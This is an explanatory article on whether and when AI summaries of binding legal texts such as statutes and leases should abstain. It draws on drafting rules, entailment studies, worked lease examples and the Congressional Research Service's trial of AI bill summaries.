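# When AI summaries of binding legal texts should abstain rather than paraphrase

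## Binding legal texts, summaries and abstention

A binding text is one whose wording creates rights and duties, such as a statute in force or a signed contract. These texts tend to be long and hard to read. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can restate them in plain words within seconds, but the restatement has no legal force. If it differs from the original on a point that matters, the reader may give up a right or miss a duty that a court will enforce. A system that writes such restatements therefore needs a way to decide when to withhold one. Abstention means withholding the restatement, either for the whole text or for one part of it. The fallback is what the reader gets instead, such as the clause in its original words or a referral to a lawyer.

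### What makes a text binding

A statute binds because a body with the power to make law has enacted it by a set procedure. In the United Kingdom a bill becomes an act once both Houses of Parliament have approved it and the monarch has given Royal Assent, according to UK Parliament's *What is an act of Parliament?* Until then it is only a proposal, as the British human rights charity BIHR explains at the start of its guide *How are laws made?* An act's sections may come into force at once, on a later date, in stages, or on a day that a minister has yet to choose, and the provisions that settle this are usually near the end of the act. Later acts can amend or repeal it, so the government's legislation website carries both the act as Parliament passed it and a revised version with the changes since. A summary of "the Act" is therefore a summary of one of these versions, which may apply to the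 whole of the UK or only to England and Wales.

A contract binds because the parties agreed to it. Traditionally only a party could enforce it, but Parliament relaxed that rule in 1999. An unsigned draft is roughly like a bill that has not yet become an act.

The United States Code, which arranges federal statutes by subject, shows how much exact wording can matter. Congress has enacted some of its titles as statutes in their own right, as the Office of the Law Revision Counsel's *Positive Law Codification* explains; Title 10, on the armed forces, is one. Title 42, on public health and welfare, is a compilation by editors, who make small technical changes of wording to fit each act into the Code. These changes are not meant to alter the substance. Courts accept Title 42 as evidence of the law, but if anyone shows that the original act reads differently, the original wording prevails.

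The UK government has published plain-English explanatory notes with most acts since 1999. The Lord Chancellor's Department's notes to the *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999* carry a warning that they "do not form part of the Act" and are not a comprehensive description of it. Lord Sainsbury (1999), answering for the trade department in the House of Lords, said that such notes help readers without legal training understand what an act does and how, but are in no way a substitute for it.

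Press statements and guidance pages are even further removed from the binding text. They may describe the law, recommend something beyond it, or announce a law that does not yet exist. *COVID-19 and the use and scrutiny of emergency powers*, a report by the UK House of Lords Constitution Committee, describes several such cases. On 23 March 2020 the Prime Minister announced on television that people "must stay at home", and the next day the Health Secretary told the Commons that the measures were "not advice; they are rules". The measures did not become law until 26 March.

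The government's website then listed three instructions: stay at home except for certain purposes, keep two metres away from other people, and wash your hands when you get back. Only the instruction to stay at home described a legal obligation. Each instruction was short and clear, but readers had no way to tell which one was law. Researchers at the University of York and the Nuffield Foundation found that 94% of the people they surveyed thought the law forbade them from intentionally coming within two metres of others. In May the chair of the National Police Chiefs' Council had to clarify that the police could not enforce the distance.

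*A Survey of Large Language Models for Law* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions that anyone relying on a legal answer needs to ask: whether the system found relevant material, what legal status that material has, and whether it supports the particular statements in the answer. A sentence can match its source exactly and still mislead if Parliament has since repealed the source. A summary can also go wrong even when the reader supplies the right document, complete and in force, and asks only for plainer words.

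### How a language model writes a summary

A language model takes in the instruction and the source text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the summary is finished. The probabilities come from patterns the model absorbed from very large amounts of text during training. The source text strongly shifts these probabilities, so most of a summary usually follows it. Nothing in this process compares the finished sentence with the source, though a developer can add such a check, and a model that reasons at length before answering may go back over the text. When a model summarizes a lease, both the wording of that lease and what leases generally provide influence the prediction, so the model can produce a sentence that is true of most leases but false of this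 one, and that reads as smoothly as an accurate one.

Fluent wording is thus no sign that the source supports a statement. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had models turn structured data into sentences and scored the results separately for faithfulness to the data and for fluency. In Upper Sorbian, a small Slavic language of eastern Germany, large models got the content right in clumsy sentences, averaging 4.85 for faithfulness but only 3.53 for fluency. The gap was 1.32 points, compared with 0.54 in English.

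Well-written summaries with unsupported content pose a greater risk to readers of legal texts than clumsy but accurate ones, and the nearest evidence comes from medicine. *Faithful by Design* (2026) examined summaries of clinical trials by three models, on a scale from one (a clear violation) to three (fully faithful). The lowest average score, 1.55, was for unsupported claims. All three models regularly added statements that could not be traced to the trial record. Summaries for patients scored slightly worse on this measure than those for other audiences, which the paper had predicted because plain language requires more paraphrasing and inference. Trial records differ from legal texts, but a tenant who asks for a plain-English summary of her lease is making a similar request.

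Such additions are usually called hallucinations. Corbo (2026), in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents*, uses the term for output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source, so it covers more than the invented court cases that have made the news. Citing a real provision does not guarantee that a summary is faithful, because, as Sun and colleagues point out, a well-formed citation does not help if the cited passage fails to support the statement.

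### Quotation, paraphrase, summary, interpretation and advice

People use these terms loosely, but the differences matter when a system has to choose between them. An invented clause on fizzy pineapple drinks illustrates this. It comes from *Legislative drafting a fictional example*, a teaching text by the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, whose lawyers draft the UK government's bills. The clause requires a notification for each reporting year and provides for a penalty.

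A quotation repeats the words of the source, as in "The Regulator may impose a penalty not exceeding £2,000". A paraphrase restates a binding text in different words, as in "the regulator can fine you up to £2,000 if you don't comply". A summary is shorter than its source and deliberately leaves things out, as in "send in your notification on time or risk a fine".

*A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization* (Akter, Çano and colleagues, 2025) describes two main types of summary, extractive and abstractive. An extractive summary copies important sentences from the document. An abstractive summary puts the main points into new sentences. Some systems mix the two. Chatbots mostly write abstractive summaries, so an AI summary of a contract is usually a paraphrase with omissions.

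Interpretation settles what the words mean where they leave room for doubt. Suppose a drinks company sends its notification on time and in the right form, but with one wrong figure. In a dispute, a court decides whether the company has failed to comply. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), a US appeal that depended on the meaning of "landscaping", Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning. Corbo describes this as an experiment, and the judge himself listed points for and against it. One of his worries was that ChatGPT defined "toboggan" only as a sled, though the word can also mean a sharp decline or, in some regions, a knitted cap.

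A paraphrase can decide a legal question without anyone noticing if it replaces ambiguous wording in a clause with a word that has a single meaning. By contrast, Sainsbury told the Lords that the purpose of official explanatory notes is neither to resolve ambiguities in an act nor to interpret points of law.

Legal advice applies the law to one person's facts and recommends a course of action, such as "your notification was late, so write to the regulator this week". Many jurisdictions restrict who may give it. Summaries can be hard to distinguish from advice, because a summary that addresses its reader as "you" sounds like advice even when the system has no information about that reader.

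### How legal drafting works

Drafters give ordinary words fixed meanings. In the pineapple clause, a "carbonated pineapple soft drink" need not contain any pineapple, only substances designed to produce the flavour, and it may contain alcohol up to a strength of 1.2%. The first "reporting year" starts on the day the section comes into force, not on 1 January. Contracts usually mark such defined terms with a capital letter, and the definition is often many pages away from the clause that relies on it.

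A clause that applies "under clause 9" cannot be understood without clause 9. Clause 9 may itself look complete, with nothing to warn the reader that a later clause attaches a consequence to using it. Sun and colleagues note that a statute may build a rule from nested conditions and exceptions, and that a contract may spread rights, duties, conditions and remedies over distant clauses. A system that works on short passages can miss these links.

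A proviso is a condition that follows the main statement, traditionally after the words "provided that". *Drafting Matters!*, the Scottish Government's manual for drafting bills, instructs drafters to prefer "if" and never to use the old-fashioned proviso that stands as a separate block after the rule it qualifies. Older statutes and private contracts still contain many provisos. A summary risks leaving them out because the sentence reads as complete before the proviso begins.

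Exceptions take certain cases out of a rule. The first English lockdown regulations made it an offence to leave home without a reasonable excuse, and the need to exercise counted as one. Without the exception for reasonable excuses, the rule would be a general ban on leaving home. The Scottish Government asks its drafters to state exceptions and qualifications separately where they can, so that the main proposition stands out. This helps someone who reads the whole provision, but the rule and its exception may then be in different sentences, and a summary can include one and omit the other.

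"Must" imposes a duty, "must not" imposes a prohibition, and "may" gives a permission or a power. In the pineapple clause, for example, the regulator may impose a penalty but does not have to. "Shall" is the traditional word for a duty. The Scottish manual now advises against using it for that purpose, though it still allows "shall" in declarations such as "There shall be a Scottish Parliament". A drafting manual from the Commonwealth lists many other ways of imposing a duty, including "is required to", "is obliged to", "is bound to" and "has to". Replacing one of these with another may leave the duty unchanged, but replacing any of them with "may" or "can" turns the duty into a choice.

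Time limits need similar care. One month from 10 July can end on 9 August or 10 August, depending on how the drafter words it, and the Scottish manual gives several model wordings that make the end date clear.

### A lease and its summary

Take an invented lease. Among its many clauses are these two:

> Clause 9: "The Tenant may terminate this Lease on the second anniversary of the Commencement Date by giving the Landlord not less than six months' written notice, provided that all Rent due has been paid."

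> Clause 14: "If the Tenant terminates under clause 9, the Tenant shall pay the Landlord a sum equal to three months' Rent."

Clause 9 is a break clause, a right to end a lease early. It contains a permission, several defined terms and a proviso. Clause 14 imposes a duty and refers back to clause 9.

Real leases are much like this, and large sums can depend on their terms. The press summary of the UK Supreme Court's *Marks and Spencer plc v BNP Paribas Services Trust Company (Jersey) Limited* (2015) describes a lease of office space in London due to run until February 2018. Marks and Spencer could end it on 24 January 2012 by giving six months' written notice. The notice would take effect only if there were no arrears of rent on that date and Marks and Spencer had paid the landlord £919,800 plus VAT, a sum equal to a year's basic rent. Marks and Spencer met both conditions, and the lease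 ended.

The tenant had also paid a full quarter's rent in advance, up to 24 March, and it sued to recover the rent for the period after it left. The lease did not provide for this refund. The High Court found for the tenant, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the reversal. A court will not read an extra term into a contract merely because the term seems fair, and the judges were especially unwilling to do so in a full and professionally drafted lease. The outcome was different for the service charge because the lease had a provision that contemplated its repayment. The court's press office ends its summary by noting that only the full judgment is authoritative.

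Now suppose that the tenant in the invented lease pastes the whole document into a chatbot and asks when she can get out. The AI summary reads:

> "You can leave after two years if you give six months' notice."

The summary sentence is twelve words long and easy to understand, and the tenant may well plan her move around it without rereading the lease. The question is whether the system should have given her that sentence or instead quoted clause 9 verbatim, summarised only part of the arrangement, referred her to a solicitor or housing adviser, or given no answer.

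## What makes a summary faithful to a legal text

A summary is faithful to a binding text if the text supports everything the summary states and the summary omits nothing that would change what its reader may, must or must not do. A summary can meet one of these conditions, support and completeness, without meeting the other. For example, a summary of a lease might include a right that the lease does not give the tenant, or it might describe her rights correctly but omit a payment she owes for using them.

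*JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025), from Université Laval in Quebec, sets nearly the same two requirements: a simplified legal text should convey the legal details and exceptions, and it should not misrepresent the law. Omissions are especially hard for readers to notice. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of language models on judicial work, describes a summary of a Supreme Court ruling that a mortgage contract was void because one party lacked the capacity to decide. The summary had the outcome right but left out the court's rebuttal of the lower court's reasoning. A model asked to evaluate the summary accepted it, and a reader without the ruling would have had little sign that anything was missing.

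Whether a summary is complete depends on its reader. If completeness meant including everything, only the full text would qualify. A summary for a tenant can omit a clause that binds only the tenant's guarantor, but a summary for the guarantor must include it.

### Truth, readability and shared wording

A summary is faithful to a particular text, so a faithful summary can still be wrong about the law, for example if the text is a repealed act. A summary can also be correct about the law but unsupported by its text, as when a summary of a lease lists a right that the tenant has under statute but that the lease never mentions. The tenant may be glad to know about the right, but she won't find a clause in the lease to show her landlord.

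Readability is also separate from faithfulness. The one-sentence summary of the invented lease would be just as readable if the lease had no break clause.

Faithfulness also does not depend on how many words a summary shares with its source. *LexFlip* (Baral, 2026) took sentences from two Quebec statutes, on car insurance and road safety, and made one small edit to each that changed its legal force. Some edits replaced *doit* (must) with *peut* (may), and others swapped the insurer with the insured. The average word overlap between the 373 edited sentences and the originals was 0.93 out of 1.

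Baral then scored them with automatic measures of similarity. One was a French version of BERTScore, a common measure that compares words using numerical representations of their meaning in context. On a scale adjusted to run from 0 to 1, it gave an average of 1.000 to identical sentences, 0.982 to the edited ones and 0.193 to unrelated ones. The edits changed the law, but they lowered the score by only about 2% of the range between identical and unrelated sentences. Across the seven measures of this type, the drop was between 2% and 4%. On a test of whether each sentence logically follows from the other, it was 67%. Baral cautions that this larger drop may be partly due to training, because such tests learn from examples with many negations and opposites like these edits. Even so, the gap is a good reason to define support by whether a summary follows from the text rather than by how closely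 it resembles the text.

### Strict entailment and what a lawyer would infer

"Follows from" has an exact meaning in logic. A text P entails a claim H if H cannot be false when P is true. P contradicts H if P and H cannot both be true. Otherwise, H is neutral, meaning that P does not settle whether H is true.

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) applies these definitions to non-disclosure agreements, contracts to keep information secret. One agreement says that nothing in it gives the recipient any right to the confidential information, which entails the claim that the agreement grants no such right. Another requires the recipient to return all tangible information on request and to confirm the destruction of electronic copies, which contradicts the claim that the recipient may keep some of the information afterwards.

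A neutral claim can be unrelated to the clause or very close to it. For example, one agreement lets the recipient use information solely for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. The claim that the recipient may use it only for purposes "stated in the Agreement" is neutral, because it assumes that the agreement states the purpose. A lawyer who knows how such agreements work might well assume this without comment. A pragmatic reading allows that assumption, but strict entailment does not.

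The paper measured how often the two standards differ. It used ContractNLI, a dataset built from 607 real non-disclosure agreements, which Koreeda and Manning published in 2021. The dataset's original labels reflected legal interpretation. Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples by hand under the strict definitions, and 109 labels changed. Of these, 71 moved from entailment to neutral and 18 from contradiction to neutral. Only 18 moved out of neutral, and the remaining two switched between entailment and contradiction.

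The paper's totals are inconsistent. Its final count is 153 entailments, 52 contradictions and 295 neutral claims, 500 in total, but it describes 400 relabelled examples, and 610 after the researchers added modified versions. It also gives the largest class as 48% of the data, which matches 295 out of 610 but not 295 out of 500. The share of labels that changed was therefore 27% if the base was 400, or 22% if it was 500. Either way, about four in five changes were to neutral.

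Two annotators agreed on 81% of the labels. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.627, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements were over whether a claim was entailed or neutral, and a logician settled them. The annotators had training in formal reasoning and worked from written guidelines, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. With long sentences, it is hard to tell whether a claim needs an extra assumption.

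Contracts rest on many unwritten assumptions. For instance, parties normally understand that a contractual duty excludes illegal ways of performing it, even without a clause to that effect. One agreement in the dataset covers information regardless of the form in which a party discloses or records it. Few lawyers would hesitate to infer that this may include information passed on by word of mouth, but the annotators labelled that claim neutral.

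A system that required strict entailment would therefore reject many statements that a careful lawyer would accept. But a system that accepted any plausible inference would treat ordinary business practice as contract terms. In an example from the paper's guidelines, a clause allows a provider to terminate the agreement. The claim that the provider must give advance notice is neutral, even if such notice is usual. When the language models in the study were asked only for a label, their most common error was marking neutral claims as entailed.

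A reasonable middle course is to require strict entailment by default and let a summary rely on an assumption only if it states the assumption. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar approach for lawyers, in which software would find the smallest set of assumptions that would settle a neutral claim and a lawyer would decide whether to accept them.

Entailment also covers only the support half of the definition. Under the paper's guidelines, "The company must disclose information to affiliates" entails "The company may disclose information to affiliates", since a company is allowed to do whatever it must do. A summary that turned this duty into a permission would therefore pass a test of support but fail on completeness, because the company would not learn that disclosure is required. Testing whether the summary entails the original would catch this error, since "may" does not entail "must".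 But a summary that leaves anything out cannot entail the whole original, so someone still has to judge which omissions matter to the reader.

### Errors that change the reader's position

The table gives an invented example of each of the main errors.

| Error | Original | Summary | Effect on the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission turned into duty | "The Tenant may insure the contents." | You must insure your belongings. | Buys cover she does not have to buy |
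| Lost condition | "The Tenant may sublet if the Landlord consents in writing." | You can sublet. | Sublets in breach of the lease |
| Wrong party | "The Insurer may cancel on 15 days' notice." | You can cancel on 15 days' notice. | Relies on a right that belongs to the insurer |
| Changed date or amount | "Claims must reach the Insurer within 30 days of the loss." | Claim within 30 days of discovering the loss. | Claims too late |
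| Flattened defined term | "Business Days", defined to exclude Saturdays | Days | Miscounts a deadline |
| Widened scope | "The Company may share data with its affiliates." | The company can share your data. | Expects her data to go to anyone |
| Lost cross-reference | "Subject to clause 12, the deposit is refundable." | You will get your deposit back. | Never looks at clause 12 |

Most of these errors have documented counterparts. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) used language models to translate legal provisions into formal rules. One provision permitted closing a consumer's complaint once the consumer had consented, but the generated rule made closing it an obligation. This error came from an early version of the instructions and did not recur with later ones. Other rules in the paper joined conditions with "and" where the law had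 "or", so a person who met one condition would wrongly conclude that she also needed to meet the other.

Beauchemin and colleagues give an example of a simplification that loses a cross-reference. A Quebec home insurance form deletes part of an exclusion "under the following conditions" and then lists them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo simplified this to "under certain conditions", so the reader no longer knows that the conditions are listed just below. Their example of a defined term is "automobile", which in Quebec covers only vehicles that run on mechanical power. "Vehicle" also covers those that people move by their own effort, so a bicycle is a vehicle but not an automobile. Because the two words are close to synonyms in everyday speech, a model writing plain language may well swap them.

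Leaving out a condition usually makes the remaining sentence false or unsupported. For example, "You can sublet" does not follow from a clause that allows subletting only with consent. A checker that compares each statement in the summary with the legal text can catch this error, but it will miss a clause that the summary leaves out entirely.

### The lease summary word by word

Clause 9 of the invented lease lets the tenant terminate "on the second anniversary of the Commencement Date" with at least six months' written notice, provided she has paid all the rent due. The summary reads: "You can leave after two years if you give six months' notice."

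"Can" is a fair rendering of "may". "Leave" is less exact than "terminate this Lease", because moving out does not in itself end a lease or the duty to pay rent. The worst change is from "on" to "after". If the Commencement Date was 1 March 2025, the tenant can end the lease only on 1 March 2027, and her notice must reach the landlord by about 1 September 2026. A tenant who relies on the summary might wait until April 2027 to give notice, expecting to be out by October. But her right to end the lease would have expired in March, and the deadline for notice would have passed the previous September. "Two years" also omits the starting point, the Commencement Date, which need not be the day she signed or moved in.

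The summary also drops "written", so she may think that a telephone call is enough. Dropping "not less than" is mostly harmless, as few people would take six months as a maximum. The summary leaves out the rent proviso altogether, and the word "if" makes this worse, because a sentence that names one condition suggests that there are no others. In the *Marks and Spencer* case, the tenant had to meet a similar condition about arrears to end its lease. The summary also omits clause 14, with its charge of three months' rent.

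Strictly, clause 9 neither supports nor contradicts the summary's claim, so the claim is neutral. Both could be true of a tenant who had paid her rent and whose landlord had agreed elsewhere to let her leave at any later date. The claim becomes a contradiction once the reader adds the ordinary assumption that a tenant can end a fixed term early only where the lease or the law allows it. A checker that flagged contradictions but passed neutral claims would have passed this sentence.

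A faithful version is three times as long but still easy to read: "You can end the lease on the second anniversary of its Commencement Date if you give your landlord at least six months' written notice and have paid all the rent due. You must then pay the landlord three months' rent."

Ken Adams, a specialist in contract drafting, examined a real case in LegalSifter's *Something Else to Not Use AI For* (2024). He gave ChatGPT one long sentence in which a consultant makes six promises to a client, AssetMark, and asked for a summary that business people would find easier. He judged the summary from GPT-4, then the newer model, markedly better than GPT-3.5's, and criticised only the GPT-4 version.

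The GPT-4 summary omitted a reference to section 3(c) and replaced three defined terms, "Services", "Deliverables" and "Indemnified Items", with "work". The consultant had promised that its work would "materially conform" to the specifications, but the summary dropped "materially", so any small deviation would seem to be a breach. It also changed "pending or threatened litigation" to "legal issues", which could include a tax inquiry. A client who read the summary would overestimate the protection the contract gave. One of his complaints, that AssetMark's name had disappeared, leaving only "systems", fits the GPT-3.5 version better, since GPT-4 wrote "the client's systems".

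Adams concludes that nobody should summarise contracts, with or without AI, because everything in a contract matters and changing the words can change its effect. He recommends an outline that points readers to the clauses. His evidence comes from a single sentence and two models that are now old, but his argument about changed words does not depend on which model is used. He goes too far in claiming that everything matters, since much of a contract makes no difference to a given reader's rights and duties. The lost "materially" does make a difference, and keeping it would have added only one word to the summary.

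### Attempts to measure legal meaning

If people could agree on a score for faithfulness, developers could train software to predict it. Beauchemin and colleagues tried this in French. They had GPT-4 Turbo simplify 297 short passages from two standard Quebec insurance forms. Five law students then rated how well each simplification preserved the legal meaning, on a scale from 1 to 10. A student first chose a bracket (7 to 10 for accurate, 2 to 6 for imprecise, 1 for plainly wrong), then took off a point for each invented fact, omission, inconsistent use of a term, or statement that contradicted the source. The researchers named the resulting dataset FrJUDGE.

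The students agreed on only 26% of the ratings. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.10, where 1 would be full agreement. Baral went back to the raw data and found that three students gave an average rating of 7.61, while the other two averaged 4.34. On 63% of the passages, the highest and lowest ratings were at least six points apart. Some of this disagreement may have arisen because the students saw each passage without the rest of the contract and had to guess at its context.

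The researchers trained JUDGEBERT, a small language model, to predict the average of the five ratings. Its predictions correlated with that average at 0.74, compared with 0.46 for the best existing measure they tried. They also checked whether it scored a sentence paired with itself at least 99% and a sentence paired with an unrelated one at most 1%. JUDGEBERT failed both checks on every pair until the researchers added 594 such pairs to its training data, and then it passed both every time.

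Baral's reanalysis raises doubts about what the ratings measure. The difference in length between a passage and its simplification correlated with the average rating at 0.641, while one student's ratings correlated with the average of the other four at only 0.597. Length is a fair indicator of omissions, which were the most common error, but it cannot detect a change from "must" to "may". Baral's published results on the edited statutes do not include JUDGEBERT, so it is unclear whether that model would detect such a change.

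Baral gave a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek the students' rules and the edited statutes, and the model gave sentences with altered legal force an average of 6.69 out of ten. The scoring rule partly explains this high average, because it treats a reversed duty as a single error and deducts one point. When Baral replaced the rules with an instruction that did not list error types, the model penalised the edits much more heavily. Counting errors is therefore a poor way to judge a legal summary, because one wrong word can do more harm than several clumsy ones.

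### Clauses with two defensible readings

The definition is hardest to apply where the text itself is unclear. Clause 9 requires that all rent due "has been paid" but does not specify whether this is tested on the day the tenant gives notice or the day the lease ends. A tenant who was in arrears when she gave notice in August and paid up in January meets the condition only on the second reading. The paraphrase "If you have paid all the rent due" keeps this ambiguity. "If you are up to date with your rent when you give notice" is smoother, but it removes the ambiguity by choosing the day of notice.

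In a Florida divorce, a prenuptial agreement obliged the husband to pay a sum that rose with the number of full years of marriage "at the time a Petition for Dissolution of Marriage is filed". The wife filed a petition in 2013, withdrew it, and filed another in 2016. She would receive $2.7 million if the first petition counted and $4.2 million if the second did, according to a case summary by Midpage (2019). A summary that said "the payment depends on how long you had been married when the divorce was filed" would favour the 2016 date, because "the divorce" suggests the petition that ended the marriage.

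The definition works for ambiguous clauses if a claim counts as supported only when it follows on every defensible reading. Under this test, a summary can include "she is owed at least $2.7 million" but not "she is owed $4.2 million", even if a court might eventually agree with the higher figure. A summary can also explain that the clause is open to two readings and give both.

If a language model could reliably identify the right reading, a summary could adopt it. In *Generative Interpretation*, Arbel and Hoffman (2024) argue that models can help courts find the ordinary meaning of contract terms, measure how ambiguous they are, and fill gaps. They gave the prenuptial clause to an OpenAI model and asked which filing counted. The model assigned a probability of 94.72% to the word "second" and 0.68% to "first". They propose the approach as a cheap additional tool for courts with few resources,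 not a replacement for judges, and acknowledge that the methods need more validation.

In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), the law professors Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein reran these experiments and found that a later version of the same OpenAI model favored "first" by more than two to one. The result also depended on how the model's answer began. "First" was twice as likely as "second" in "the ___ filing", but "second" was five times as likely as "first" in "the date of the ___ filing". When the professors made the question multiple-choice, GPT-3.5 picked option A about 91% of the time, whichever answer was listed there. They also asked ChatGPT Judge Newsom's questions about landscaping and got the opposite answer to his.

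Their second criticism is that a consistent answer can still be wrong, so someone has to show that a model's word predictions track what a legal text means. They chose Arbel and Hoffman's experiments because they considered them the most careful of their kind. The models they tested are old by now, and newer ones' answers may vary less, but greater consistency would not resolve this criticism.

Hoffman replied in a 2026 post, *Contract MadLibs*, to the charge that legal meaning has no "ground truth" to test against. The post describes an experiment from a draft paper, *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026). Arbel and Hoffman hid one negotiated term in each of three real contracts and asked people and models to choose it from four options. Lay readers were right about half the time and the models about 88% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the contracts to favour the other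 side, the models' accuracy at recovering the original term fell to 60%, which suggests they had drawn on the document and not only on general knowledge. With no contract, they still scored 68%. In a further 119 contracts, overall accuracy was 87%, but all six models missed the same five, each of which reversed a usual market term.

This answers the critics, since the parties had written the hidden terms and the researchers could check each guess. It applies less well to a clause like the one in the prenuptial agreement, where no hidden term settles which filing the couple meant. The five shared failures matter more for summaries, because a reader most needs accuracy where her contract departs from the usual terms, and there all the models made the same mistake by predicting the usual terms.

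Arbel and Hoffman's work may still have a more modest use in a summarising system. In one experiment they asked models the same legal question in twenty wordings and counted the answers. If the answers split, the clause may be open to two readings, and the system has a reason not to choose one for the reader. The split may also come from the wording of the questions, as it did with the prenuptial agreement, so a split only justifies looking at the clause again. Unanimous answers would not prove that the clause is clear either, because models can share a wrong expectation.

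## How often AI summaries of legal texts fail

The most direct evidence comes from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the nonpartisan office in the US Library of Congress that writes the official summaries of federal bills on Congress.gov. The Library's *Fiscal 2027 Budget Justification* (2026) reports that CRS published 5,407 bill summaries in fiscal 2025. Members have introduced more than 14,000 bills in the current two-year Congress. Robert Newlen, the Acting Librarian of Congress, told senators that this is more than the 12-person summary staff can handle, according to the government technology news site FedScoop.

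### The trial at the Congressional Research Service

CRS hoped that language models would clear the backlog. Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* (2024) reported that it was working on five models for this in March 2024. Newlen, then the interim director of CRS, wanted to use them soon so that his staff could spend more time on analysis, but he was also cautious. CRS had reviewed some AI-written bill summaries that Politico offered its subscribers, and he said they "did not pass the test", according to FedScoop's *Congressional Research Service looking at AI for bill summaries*.

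The Congressional Research Service (CRS) tested six models over two years on about 1,000 bills. Less than 3% of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026). The congressional news site Legis1 puts the total at 3,000 summaries, which would mean that fewer than 90 passed. The results came out on 25 June 2026, when CRS director Karen Donfried appeared before the Committee on House Administration.

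CRS then set a more modest goal. "Maybe AI can't help us produce a bill summary out of the gate," Donfried told the Committee on House Administration. Her staff have broken the work into steps and are looking for ones that software can do. One is to pick out the bills heading for a vote, so that analysts can summarise those first. A model trained on legislative data would have to wait until Congress pays for a new AI platform at the Library of Congress. The Library has asked for $5.4 million a year for the platform, including $1.6 million for CRS to hire five data scientists and buy software and computing.

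One of the six AI models that CRS gave its staff in fiscal 2025 summarises public comments on proposed regulations. These comments are not legally binding, and an analyst who wants the gist of many comments can tolerate a mistake about one. A mistake in a bill summary, however, misinforms everyone who relies on it to learn what the bill would do.

### Why 3% is not a hallucination rate

In the trial, 97% of AI summaries of bills failed to meet at least one of several standards. A summary that got every provision right could still fail because it rambled, dwelt on a minor section or repeated the sponsor's view that the bill "protects families", so the figure does not show how often the summaries were wrong.

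The overall pass rate falls quickly when a summary must meet several standards at once. If a summary is equally likely to meet each of the four standards, and the results are independent, an overall pass rate of 3% corresponds to about 42% on each standard, since 0.42 to the fourth power is roughly 0.03. If 90% of the summaries were accurate, the overall rate could still be 3% with pass rates of about 32% on each of the other three standards. The results are probably not independent, because an incoherent summary is more likely to be inaccurate too. The published figure is consistent with anywhere from almost none to almost all of the summaries being accurate.

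CRS also has reason to be stricter than most readers. It serves both parties, and Newlen said in 2024 that it had to be "absolutely assured" of the quality of the information. A tenant who wants to understand her lease doesn't need a politically neutral summary and can tolerate clumsy sentences. The only failures that matter to her are inaccuracies and any omissions that affect her rights or duties.

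Bills also differ from binding texts, since misreading the summary of a proposal doesn't change anyone's rights. But a bill can be harder to summarise than an act or a contract, because many bills consist of edits to existing law. A bill might provide, for example, that section 5(b) of some act "is amended by striking 'may' and inserting 'shall'". To say what would become compulsory, a model given only the bill has to look up section 5(b), recall it or guess. A lease usually contains most of what its summary needs, so the CRS figure may be too pessimistic for leases.

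Donfried gave the figure while asking for money to move to more specialised models, which was a reason to stress the weakness of the existing ones. CRS staff were also judging software that could take over part of their own work. But CRS badly needed the trial to succeed. In March 2026, Newlen called bill summaries the Library's top priority among its uses of AI (*Fiscal 2027 Budget Request*). CRS had a backlog of thousands and little to gain from rejecting usable summaries, so the low pass rate is credible evidence about whether it could publish these summaries under its own name.

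CRS has not named the six models and gives only a combined figure for them, so one model could have been good and the other five poor. But fewer than 90 of the 3,000 summaries passed. If each model wrote 500 summaries and one model wrote all those that passed, its pass rate was still below 18%. That limit could be higher if the models wrote unequal numbers of summaries. Even so, it is unlikely that any model in the trial could have replaced an analyst.

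### Summarising, searching and remembering

Published error rates for "legal AI" often describe tasks other than summarising. In the CRS trial, the models worked on particular bills. A chatbot that answers a question about tenancy law without a source document relies on its training. A legal research tool searches a collection of cases and statutes, then writes an answer from what it finds. These tasks go wrong in different ways, so an error rate for one is weak evidence about the others.

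The highest error rates have come from tests in which models answered from memory. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues asked models verifiable questions about randomly chosen US federal court cases. GPT-4 gave false answers 58% of the time, and Meta's Llama 2 did so 88% of the time. Both models are now old, and most of the cases were obscure. A person who pastes in her lease avoids much of this problem because the model does not need to remember what the lease says.

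Searching for sources helps, but it can introduce errors of its own. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put about 200 legal questions to commercial research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. The hallucination rate was about 17% for both Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, and about 33% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. A tool could fail by finding the wrong case or by misreporting the right one, and only the second failure resembles a bad summary. The companies have changed their products since 2024, so these rates describe earlier versions.

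Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI both hallucinated on 17% of the questions, but they were not equally reliable. Ask Practical Law AI either declined to answer or gave an answer without proper support on more than 60% of the questions, so hallucinations made up more than two in five of its remaining answers. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, so hallucinations made up only about one in five of its complete answers. An error rate for a system that sometimes abstains means little without the share of questions it answered, because a system can lower its rate over all questions by answering fewer of them.

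Search can also lead a model to summarise something other than the law. In one case, Google's AI summary, which appears above the ordinary search results, stated a Pennsylvania disclosure rule that does not exist, which it had taken from a vendor's blog. The summary may have been faithful to the blog, in which case a checker that compared the two would have approved it. To catch this error, the system would have had to check whether the blog was a source of law.

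CRS's next trial could mix these tasks together. CRS plans to test ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot, some of which routinely search the web. If an analyst gives such a tool only a bill number, it may summarise the sponsor's press release instead of the bill. If she pastes in the full text, she is testing whether the tool can read a bill. The trial will be much more informative if CRS records which of these happened.

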